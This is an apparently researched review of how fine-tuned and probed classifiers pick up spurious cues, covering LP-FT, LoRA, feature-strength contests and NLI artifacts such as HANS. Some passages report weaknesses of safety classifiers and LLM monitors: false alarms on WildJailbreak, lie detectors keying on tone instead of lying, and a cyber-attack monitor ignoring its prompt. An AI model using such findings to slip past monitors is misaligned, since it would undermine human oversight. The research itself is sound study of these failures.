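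Early stopping helped little, as the theory predicts. Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose settings for full fine-tuning and the probe, including when to stop fine-tuning. This gave both methods an unfair advantage, but full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but only slightly less, whereas in the linear model features perpendicular to the training data do not move at all. In a real network the same weights process every image, so fine-tuning changes the features of almost all images to some degree. LP-FT moved both sets of features only about a twentieth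 as far.

Full fine-tuning outperforms the probe when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted Living-17 test, while the probe scored 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely replicates the training data, fine-tuning scored almost 10 points higher.

The result can also depend on the details of training. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) repeated the CIFAR-10 to STL test with the same type of network, a ResNet-50. Full fine-tuning scored 89.6% and the probe 81.9%, the reverse of the earlier order. Fine-tuning had changed the features considerably, so a large change is not necessarily harmful.

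### Probing before fine-tuning in language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024) extended the theory to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which estimates how a small training step on one example changes the model's output on another. The estimate treats the output as a linear function of the weights near their starting values.

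Write V for the head, now a matrix with one row per label, and J(x) for the derivatives of the features g(x) with respect to the encoder's weights. Let δᵢ be the difference between the correct label of example i and the model's predicted probabilities, and η the learning rate. Training then changes the scores and the features of a text x by

change in scores = η Σ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ,

change in features = η Σ J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ Vᵀ δᵢ,

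where P(x, xᵢ) = (g(x) · g(xᵢ) + 1) I, with I the identity matrix, and F(x, xᵢ) = V J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ Vᵀ. P is the effect of changing the head, which a probe shares. F is the effect of changing the encoder, which a probe lacks. For a linear encoder, J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ is zero whenever x is perpendicular to xᵢ, so the formula reproduces Kumar and colleagues' result.

The formulas show two reasons why LP-FT changes features less. First, the predictions are already fairly good after probing, so δᵢ is small. Second, the head V is much larger. V appears twice in F but only once in the change in features, so doubling V quadruples the encoder's effect on the scores but only doubles the movement of the features. With a larger head, the features therefore move less for a given change in the scores.

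Probing enlarges the head because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the scores for correct labels grow, and probing can raise those scores only by changing the head. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, probing raised the size of RoBERTa-base's head from 0.8 to 31, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.8. The features moved by 21.2 under full fine-tuning and by 3.3 in the second stage of LP-FT. Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the head before fine-tuning, and a larger head generally led to smaller feature changes.

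LP-FT improved accuracy only modestly. On eight standard language-understanding tests, it beat full fine-tuning on five by 0.3 to 3.2 points, tied on one, and lost by less than a point on two. The plain probe scored much lower on most of them. On RTE, for example, it scored 57.7%, compared with 74.7% for full fine-tuning and 76.8% for LP-FT.

In another experiment, closer to the case of narrow training data, Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa-base on 3,000 Amazon reviews with three sentiment labels and tested it on three other sentiment datasets.

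| Accuracy (%) | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Probe, then LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

Unlike in the image experiments, the probe did worse than full fine-tuning on every out-of-distribution test, by almost 16 points on SST-5. This does not contradict the theory, which assumes that a linear head on the pretrained features can do the task well. Full fine-tuning also beat the probe with GPT-2 when both were trained on emoticon tweets and tested on hand-labelled ones.

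The results undermine the idea that smaller feature changes mean better transfer. Plain LoRA moved the features of the Amazon reviews by 11.6, compared with 2.2 for LoRA after a probe, yet plain LoRA was more accurate on all three other collections. LP-FT's advantage over full fine-tuning, at most 1.3 points, is also within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning can even make a task feature easier to read from the encoder's vectors.

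LP-FT can also make the model badly overconfident, because a large head produces extreme probabilities. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing all scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without changing any predicted label.

The kernel account is an approximation. It describes a single pass of gradient descent near the starting weights, but the models in the experiments trained for ten passes over the data.

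More recently, Yang and Park (2026) tested feature preservation directly, although not on text classification, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers on the same kind of data about the positions of cities, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used four cities that were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two groups.

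The median model answered 89% of new in-distribution questions correctly, but out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalise better (the correlation between the size of the change and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.40). When Yang and Park penalised changes to the features, models with good features still learned the task, but those with poor features could no longer fit the training distribution. Without the penalty, fine-tuning had reshaped the poor features until they fitted, which hid this difference.

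They found a similar but smaller effect in Pythia-160M, a small open language model with ten public versions that differ only in random seed. The task was to combine two facts about invented people and places, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. For the version that did worst, penalising changes to its existing features raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 22.2% to between 24.4% and 29.1%. Training it to imitate the deep-layer features of a better version helped more, raising accuracy to 40.3%.

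### Does training fewer weights help?

If changing the encoder causes the damage, LoRA may not prevent it. LoRA trains only small added matrices, but that does not guarantee a small change in the model. Tomihari and Sato prove that, in the linear model, LoRA's encoder term F is approximately that of full fine-tuning multiplied by a constant that depends on LoRA's settings. LoRA should then behave much like full fine-tuning with a different step size for the encoder.

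LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model's weights in quite different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) decomposes each weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. After LoRA training, some of the top-ranked directions bore little resemblance to any in the pretrained matrix. These "intruder dimensions" did not appear after full fine-tuning, even though it trains far more parameters.

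Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, ran a controlled comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning for classifying chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe. They used two versions of Ettin, a language model with about 400 million weights. One reads text in both directions and the other only from left to right. LoRA trained about 8 million weights and full fine-tuning 396 million. Both methods used the same 29,095 training prompts, with 15 runs per condition. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

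At learning rates taken from earlier research, the two-directional model scored 84.6% with full fine-tuning and 82.6% with LoRA. The left-to-right model showed a similar gap of almost 3 points. Alderete and colleagues then searched for the best learning rate for each method on the two-directional model. LoRA reached 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference well within the 2-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. The original gap came mostly from a learning rate that was too high for LoRA.

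This should make readers cautious about other comparisons. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments, for example, LoRA scored 50.9% on the two-label sentiment test SST-2 in all five runs, probably because the model had learned to give every text the same label. When LoRA followed the training of a probe, it scored 94.2%.

Training fewer weights did not make the prompt classifiers more robust either. At the original learning rates, the bidirectional model scored 69.6% with full fine-tuning and 63.8% with LoRA on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised harmful requests. It wrongly flagged 27% of harmless prompts that look harmful with full fine-tuning and 38% with LoRA. LoRA's learning rate was too high in these runs, so the results do not show that full fine-tuning is inherently more robust, but they also do not support the idea that LoRA protects a classifier simply by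 training fewer weights. Projecting LoRA's gradients to restrict the direction of its updates is a different approach.

Models fine-tuned with either method wrongly flagged 27–66% of the harmless prompts, while Ministral 3 8B, which has about 20 times as many weights and was given only a prompt, flagged 2–3%. Ministral scored below most of the fine-tuned models on the original test set. On the set containing these harmless prompts, the classifiers with a separate head also ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones less reliably than Ministral did, so changing their threshold would not close the gap. The fine-tuned models may have done worse because fine-tuning damaged their pretrained features, because they relied on a cue such as alarming vocabulary, or because they were smaller and pretrained differently. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

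The text the model was trained to write mattered more than the number of weights trained. When Alderete and colleagues trained the left-to-right model to give a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason, LoRA's in-distribution score rose from 78.7% to 82.7%, matching full fine-tuning, and its false alarms on the harmless prompts fell from 66% to 29%. Replacing the reason with a fixed sentence of the same length brought no gain in accuracy, and using reasons written for other prompts brought only part of the gain. Because the reason came after the verdict, it could not influence the verdict at test time, so the benefit must have come from training. Part of the gain may reflect a poorly chosen learning rate for LoRA, since lowering the rate alone raised the verdict-only score by 1.7 points.

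### Damaged features and preferred cues

Feature distortion and shortcut learning both lower accuracy on new data, but either can occur without the other. In the restaurant example, features are distorted even though no spurious cue is present, since praise for food is a legitimate task feature. Grunenwald and colleagues' linear probes relied on spurious cues even though the encoder, and therefore its features, never changed.

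Trivedi and colleagues measured how much models relied on a cue under each training method. They joined a photograph of an object or animal to a picture of a handwritten digit and took the label from the photograph. The digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training examples. They then tested the models on photographs from a different collection, once with matching digits and once with random digits. The difference between the two scores shows how much a model relied on the digit.

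| Training method | Digit matches label in training | Accuracy with matching digits (%) | Accuracy with random digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95% | 91.6 | 79.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95% | 98.1 | 60.2 |
| LP-FT | 95% | 97.9 | 84.2 |
| Linear probe | 100% | 95.1 | 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 97.9 | 27.0 |
| LP-FT | 100% | 95.9 | 75.5 |

Full fine-tuning relied on the digit most. When the digits became random, it lost 38 points after training at 95% agreement and 71 points after training at 100%. The probe, which used frozen features, relied on the digit less but still lost 12 and 18 points. LP-FT did best on random digits at 95% agreement, so some change to the encoder was useful there, but at 100% it did slightly worse than the probe.

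The two failures also need different tests. Comparing probes on original and fine-tuned features, as Tsou and colleagues did, tests for distortion. To look for a shortcut, a developer has to change the cue while keeping the task features fixed, as in the random-digit test.

LP-FT can also preserve a shortcut. Fine-tuning that starts from the probe's head makes few changes if the probe already fits the training data. In the restaurant example, this protected the right answer. But if the probe fits the data by using a cue, the remaining errors are small, so fine-tuning does little to develop the task features. Trivedi and colleagues tried to make the probe less dependent on simple cues, for example by training it on features altered to make its predictions less certain. With the photographs and digits, their modified versions of LP-FT gained at least 2 points on the random-digit test. On three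 ordinary image datasets without a planted cue, the gains were mostly small or absent.

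## Which of two cues a classifier learns: controlled contests

In Trivedi and colleagues' strictest test, the digit and the photograph predicted the training labels equally well, but the fully fine-tuned model relied mostly on the digit. In such cases, something other than predictive value must determine which cue the model learns.

Which of two cues a classifier learns may depend on how easily the model can extract each one before training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts evidence for this that Hermann and Lampinen found in image models in 2020. When two features were equally predictive, the models usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could decode better from the untrained network.

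Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found a similar pattern in text. They fine-tuned several models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets that each paired a grammatical rule with a spurious cue. In one dataset the cue was a negation word, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The counterexample "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation word but breaks the rule for using "ever". They measured how many bits it takes to describe the rule and the cue, each given the model's vectors, with fewer bits meaning easier extraction. They then looked for the smallest share of counterexamples that brought the model's F1 above 0.99. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT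 and −0.67 for T5. Lovering and colleagues note that this correlation across datasets does not establish a cause.

### Thirty-seven features, two at a time

The August 2026 study of feature strength, which supplied the earlier example of Spanish code and English prose, tests pairs of features to see which one a classifier learns. A feature here is a property of the text with two possible values, such as Spanish or English. The 37 features include capital letters, formal register, storytelling, lying and sycophancy, as well as marks added to the text, such as an emoji or a random string of characters.

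Each contest needs four kinds of passage, which the study arranges in a two-by-two grid:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

Language and text type both predict the label perfectly in the training cells, but they predict different labels in the test cells. The fine-tuned model labeled Spanish prose X and English code Y, so it had learned to classify by language rather than text type.

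The 37 features form 666 pairs, of which 663 could fill a valid grid. The author trained on each of those 663 pairs in both directions, so English code also competed against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. All of them used Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smaller Qwen3 models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages. The author gave it a topic and asked for a text with the required value of both features, and a short program added the planted marks and transformations such as capital letters. Both classes used the same pool of topics so that topic would not predict the label. For medical and non-medical texts, each topic had two versions, such as reopening a blocked artery and reopening a clogged drain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each feature separately to check that every passage belonged in its cell. The author matched passage lengths in the test cells but not in the training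 cells. Length barely predicted which feature would win, with a score of 0.53 where chance is 0.50.

The study compares three classifiers. The first is the language model itself, with all its weights fine-tuned to produce the right letter when a prompt shows a passage and asks whether it belongs to category X or Y. The second is a linear probe on the frozen model's activations, averaged over every token of the passage. The third is also a linear probe, but it uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

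### Feature strength as a rating

To score a contest between features A and B, the author takes the log-odds that the classifier assigns to the label A indicates, as opposed to the label B indicates. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the average log-odds in the two test cells. The margin is

M(A, B) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2.

A positive margin means that the classifier follows cue A. The margin is measured in nats (natural-log units), so 5 nats corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. Averaging the two cells cancels any general preference for answering X, because A indicates X in one cell and Y in the other.

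The author then looks for one number per feature, its strength s, such that

M(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

for all pairs at once, using least squares. Elo ratings in chess have the same form: a lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, whoever the players are. If three features had strengths of 12, 7 and 4, for instance, the strongest should beat the others by 5 and 8 nats. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every strength would change nothing.

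A single strength score per feature may not predict which of two features a classifier learns, since A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. To test whether it does, the author left out one pair of features at a time, fitted the strengths on the remaining pairs, and predicted the missing result.

| | Full fine-tuning | Probe on averaged activations |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
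| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with strengths in four other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The four other models include Llama, OLMo and larger Qwen3 models, so the ranking is not specific to one model. However, the write-up describes this check in one place as covering 21 features and in another as covering all 37.

Strength also depends on the training method. The rank correlation between fine-tuning strengths and probe strengths is 0.63, which is moderate by most standards, though the author calls it weak. The correlation between the margins of individual contests is 0.52. On the first 21 features the author tried, the rank correlation was 0.87. The planted marks and the features related to AI safety, which the author added later, account for most of the disagreement.

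### What makes a feature strong

For probes there is a simple explanation. Suppose that each feature shifts a passage's average activation by a fixed amount, so that

h = m ± a ± b,

where m is the overall mean, and a and b are the shifts due to features A and B. In the training cells the signs agree, and the two classes have means m + a + b and m − a − b. A strongly regularised linear probe points roughly along the difference between these means, which is the direction a + b. A test passage with conflicting features lies at m + a − b. Its score relative to the midpoint m is

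(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the average activation further, and a feature's strength is roughly the squared length of its shift. The angle between a and b has no effect. Reversing the pairing swaps the two brackets and gives the same result, which fits the finding that the direction of pairing made almost no difference to probes. The measured shifts predicted probe strength well, even for unusual features such as capital letters and random strings, although real activations do not add up this neatly.

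Shifts in the average activation over all tokens explain fine-tuning less well. Planted marks in particular were much stronger under fine-tuning than their shifts would suggest. The author's intuition, which they could not confirm, is that a random string occurring once in a long passage barely changes the average, but fine-tuning can teach the model to attend to it. Shifts at the answer token give some support for this, because a mark can affect the activation there without being spread through the passage. These shifts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for shifts in the average.

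A single rating per feature also cannot describe some of the fine-tuning results. When the model was trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood. When the confident texts were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned confidence. Training was unstable when the two features had similar strength. In about 40% of these runs, the model gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature it learned.

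### Lying and sycophancy among the weakest features

The language a passage is written in and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both change almost every word. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest.

In one contest, the lies in the training data were emotional in tone and the truthful texts were flat. Every sentence in one flat-toned test passage was false, including the claim that clockwork engines beneath the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier still grouped the passage with the flat, truthful texts, at odds of about 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on data with any such regularity will probably detect something other than lying.

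That passage came from an experiment that exaggerated the losing feature, here by making every sentence a blatant lie. Exaggeration moved the fine-tuned model towards the losing feature by 3.7 nats on average and reversed 58% of the close contests. It did not reverse the decisive contests, because their margins were 10 to 30 nats. The probe moved by only 0.22 nats, and one of its 663 contests reversed.

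The author repeated the contests involving safety features on Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times as large. All of these features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness by a good deal. Lying and sycophancy gained less and stayed near the bottom. Increasing model size alone is therefore an unreliable remedy. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for text generation in Tülu 3, a family of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and the same supervised training data. For example, the models had learned to leave out their usual introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model had learned such accidental patterns in the data most consistently, but all three showed them clearly.

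### Naming the intended feature

A developer usually knows what the classifier is meant to detect, even without knowing which cues the data contain. The author therefore described the intended feature in the prompt. For numerical density, the author told the model to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained, to ignore everything else, and to answer X for many figures and Y for almost none. The training examples were the same as before.

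Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it in the large majority of cases, including most cases where that feature had been losing. The shift did not always reverse the result, and the classifier moved away from some of the strongest features when they were named. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well for all the safety features, including lying.

The probe on averaged activations hardly moved, although the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. Naming the feature thus changes the model's answer more than its representation of the text. The author concludes that when the spurious correlation cannot be removed, fine-tuning may be easier than probing to steer towards the intended feature. Transfer scores alone would not reveal this advantage.

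Naming a feature in the training prompt can help determine what a classifier learns, but rewriting the prompt after training may do little, because the model may stop using the prompt once it has learned the task. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 models with LoRA to answer whether a conversation involved a cyber attack. The trained classifier also flagged requests related to chemical weapons and misinformation, which the question did not cover. When the researchers changed the question to whether the user was French, it still answered yes to the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it had answered the new question correctly before training. Further training on general instructions largely repaired both faults but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

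The opposite approach is to name the cue in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The training prompt included an instruction to give reviews that mention ambiance a higher score, and the test prompt left it out. On test reviews with the correlation reversed, the best such training prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the pattern, so training builds less of it into the model's default behaviour.

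This method requires someone to have identified the cue. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse. The cue was also unusually visible in the main experiment, because each prompt listed the concepts the review mentioned. The method still clearly outperformed the alternatives in a second experiment, which used food as the cue and included no such list.

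### Breaking the correlation with a few examples

The feature-strength study also tested a remedy in which passages from the test cells were added to the training set and labelled by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the effect depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their share of the data. Even a developer with a very large training set may therefore need only a modest number of them.

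In a related test, the author added all of one test cell to the training data and tested the classifier on the other. For example, a classifier meant to detect code was trained on Spanish code, English prose and English code, then tested on Spanish prose. The extra cell moved nearly every contest towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier handled the remaining cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the cue was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats. Most of these failures involved safety features such as lying.

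### The author's doubts

The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the study's conclusions is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The author designed the experiments but left much of the work to the AI coding agent Claude Code and an AI research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both often misinterpreted the author's instructions. The author read the resulting reports, ran an automated reviewer and confirmed that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail.

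The author is most concerned about the data pipeline, because one model wrote nearly all the passages, another checked them, and the author looked through only a sample. If Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote lies in a recognisable style, for example, the measured strength of lying would partly reflect the strength of that style. The contests are also more extreme than most real data, where a cue rarely matches the label in every example. When the author extended the design from two features to six, the results from fine-tuning and probes agreed less closely.

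These doubts affect the exact ratings more than the general pattern. Using different models and hand-designed sentences, Lovering and colleagues had already found that a pretrained model's representations help predict which property the fine-tuned model will use.

### Attention heads that respond to actors' names

Ratings predict which feature a classifier learns but do not explain how a cue affects the model's answer. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced this process for actors' names in film reviews. Names are convenient cues because researchers can insert them into any review and control how often each one occurs with a positive or negative label.

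The model was GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier words and add it to the vector at the current position. Eshuijs and colleagues found specific heads that focused on the actors' names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. A name could therefore influence the label before the model had taken the critic's opinion into account.

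After locating these heads, Eshuijs and colleagues could counter the cue by selectively switching them off. The finding fits the idea that fine-tuning can make a model attend to a small mark that hardly changes the average activation.

However, an attention head can easily focus on an actor's name because it occupies only one or two words, whereas a cue such as formal style is spread over the whole text. GPT-2 is also small and old, so attention heads in a current model may specialize differently.

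### The angle between label and cue

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looked for a warning sign that a developer could monitor during fine-tuning. At regular intervals, Singh fitted two linear probes to the activations in each layer, one to predict the label and one to predict the cue. If their weight vectors are w_c and w_s, the measure is

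CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (|w_c| |w_s|),

short for correlation-dependent representational entanglement. It is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. The idea is that a model can encode a cue harmlessly as long as the cue's direction stays separate from the one it uses for the label.

Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three cues. The first two cues were in film-review sentences. In one, negative examples were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive examples began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third cue was the number of words shared by two sentences, in a task that tests whether one follows from the other. When 99% of the training examples had the capitalisation cue, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%.

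Singh then added a term to the training loss to penalize overlap between the two directions. The table gives accuracy on test data where the cue was absent or did not predict the label.

| Cue | Model | Standard fine-tuning (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 |
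| Shared words | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 |

When capitalisation was the cue, the penalty lowered Llama's final CDRE from 0.28 to 0.07, which means the angle widened from about 74 to 86 degrees. When the speaker prefix was the cue, CDRE was already below 0.01 and the penalty did not help. Singh concludes that CDRE can indicate when a remedy is worth applying.

These results need replication before a developer relies on them. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, an unlikely coincidence across two models and two tasks. The reported values come from one random seed. An appendix adds curves for three more seeds, but the graph titles describe the variation as "illustrative".

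CDRE also tracked the damage less closely than Singh argues. In the first set of experiments, Llama's accuracy with and without the cue differed by 30 points for the speaker prefix and 15 points for shared words, but CDRE in its deeper layers was roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for both. Capitalisation hurt Llama more than Gemma, although Gemma had the higher CDRE. The measure may be noisy, because Singh fitted the sentiment probes on 100 examples, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations.

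More data may have helped more than the penalty did. With the capitalisation cue, Llama's accuracy under standard fine-tuning was 49.0% in the first experiment and 69.6% in the comparison with the penalty. The cue appeared in 99% of training examples both times, but the training set grew from 2,000 to 10,000 examples, so the number without the cue rose from 20 to 100. This fits the feature-strength result, where the number of counterexamples mattered but their share did not.

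## Natural language inference: word overlap and negation as cues

The shared-words cue in Singh's experiments comes from natural language inference (NLI). A classifier for this task reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". Its three hypotheses, slightly reworded, are:

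| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least three people are on the dock. |
| Neutral | The woman sells the sticks to support her family. |
| Contradiction | The woman does not accept money for the sticks. |

The example comes from SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs. To create it, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI, a later collection, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

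### How crowd workers left cues

The three hypotheses above illustrate three habits of the workers who wrote them. Workers often wrote true sentences by making the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a purpose, a cause or an adjective. They wrote false sentences by negating something or choosing an activity, such as sleeping, that rules out most others. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts.

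Workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions. The SNLI guidelines used the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment example and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

Any single word reveals the label of only a small share of examples. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, the most common occurs in only 7.6% of contradictions. Together, though, the cues cover more examples, and the length of the hypothesis is also a cue. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

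Workers also wrote true sentences by deleting words from the premise. This created a second kind of cue, which depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

### Training on the hypothesis alone

A partial-input test measures how well a classifier can predict the label from one part of the input. The researcher trains a classifier on the hypotheses and labels, without the premises, and compares its accuracy with that of always choosing the most frequent label.

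At least three groups published the hypothesis-only test in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, and scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, where always guessing the most frequent label would score about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and scored 69.0% and about 55%. They tested ten datasets and beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six. One of the six was a dataset its builders generated from templates, so crowd workers are not the only source of such cues.

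*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also contain cues that let classifiers predict the label without seeing the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing patterns that differ from people's.

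*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, December 2025) repeated the test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, which scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. The hypothesis-only score is lower than fastText's from 2018, so such scores depend on the classifier, and the hypotheses may contain more information about the labels than any one score shows.

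### A cue in the data is not yet a cue in the model

A partial-input score shows that the hypothesis predicts the label, but a model given both sentences may reach the same answers by comparing them. The score therefore doesn't support Román Jaimes's claim that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects spurious correlations. A low score also wouldn't show that a dataset has no spurious cues, because a classifier that isn't given the premise cannot detect word overlap.

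Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test examples into those that fastText classified correctly without the premise ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). They tested three models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MNLI. They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts.

The gap is suggestive, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording or a doubtful label. The model's 72.7% accuracy is also far above chance on examples that fastText misclassifies from the hypothesis, so the model must have used the premise for many of them.

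### HANS, a challenge set for word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a challenge set in which word overlap does not predict the label. They suspected that models follow three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before. For each rule, the table gives an example where it fails and the accuracy of BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| Rule of thumb | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | Accuracy when entailed (%) | Accuracy when not entailed (%) |
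|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent: it entails any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

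McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs. They combined the "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "not entailed", so random guessing would score 50%. BERT had scored 84% on the MNLI test set, but it labeled nearly every pair in HANS as entailed. It mislabeled every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, such as the premise "The senators mentioned the artist" with the hypothesis "The artist mentioned the senators".

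The sentences are somewhat unnatural, so McCoy and colleagues also tested people. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers made mistakes about equally often on both kinds of pair, while BERT's mistakes were nearly all in one direction, which difficulty alone would not explain.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, then trained a linear probe on its features to predict the labels of HANS pairs. The probe classified other HANS pairs with 95.6% accuracy, although the fine-tuned model had been right on only 32.4% of the pairs that were not entailed. With shuffled labels, the probe scored 56%. They conclude that the encoder captures what the task requires but the classification head's decision boundary is in the wrong place.

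The result shows that the features distinguish the two classes. It is weaker evidence that the encoder has learned inference, because the probe was trained on labelled examples from the same few templates used to test it, and could have learned to recognise the templates.

In a second experiment, Delbari and Pilehvar removed the overlap cue from MNLI by keeping equal numbers of each label at every level of overlap, which left 235,000 of the 392,000 training pairs.

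| Training data | Correct on entailed HANS pairs (%) | Correct on non-entailed HANS pairs (%) | HANS average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 97.7 | 32.4 | 65.0 |
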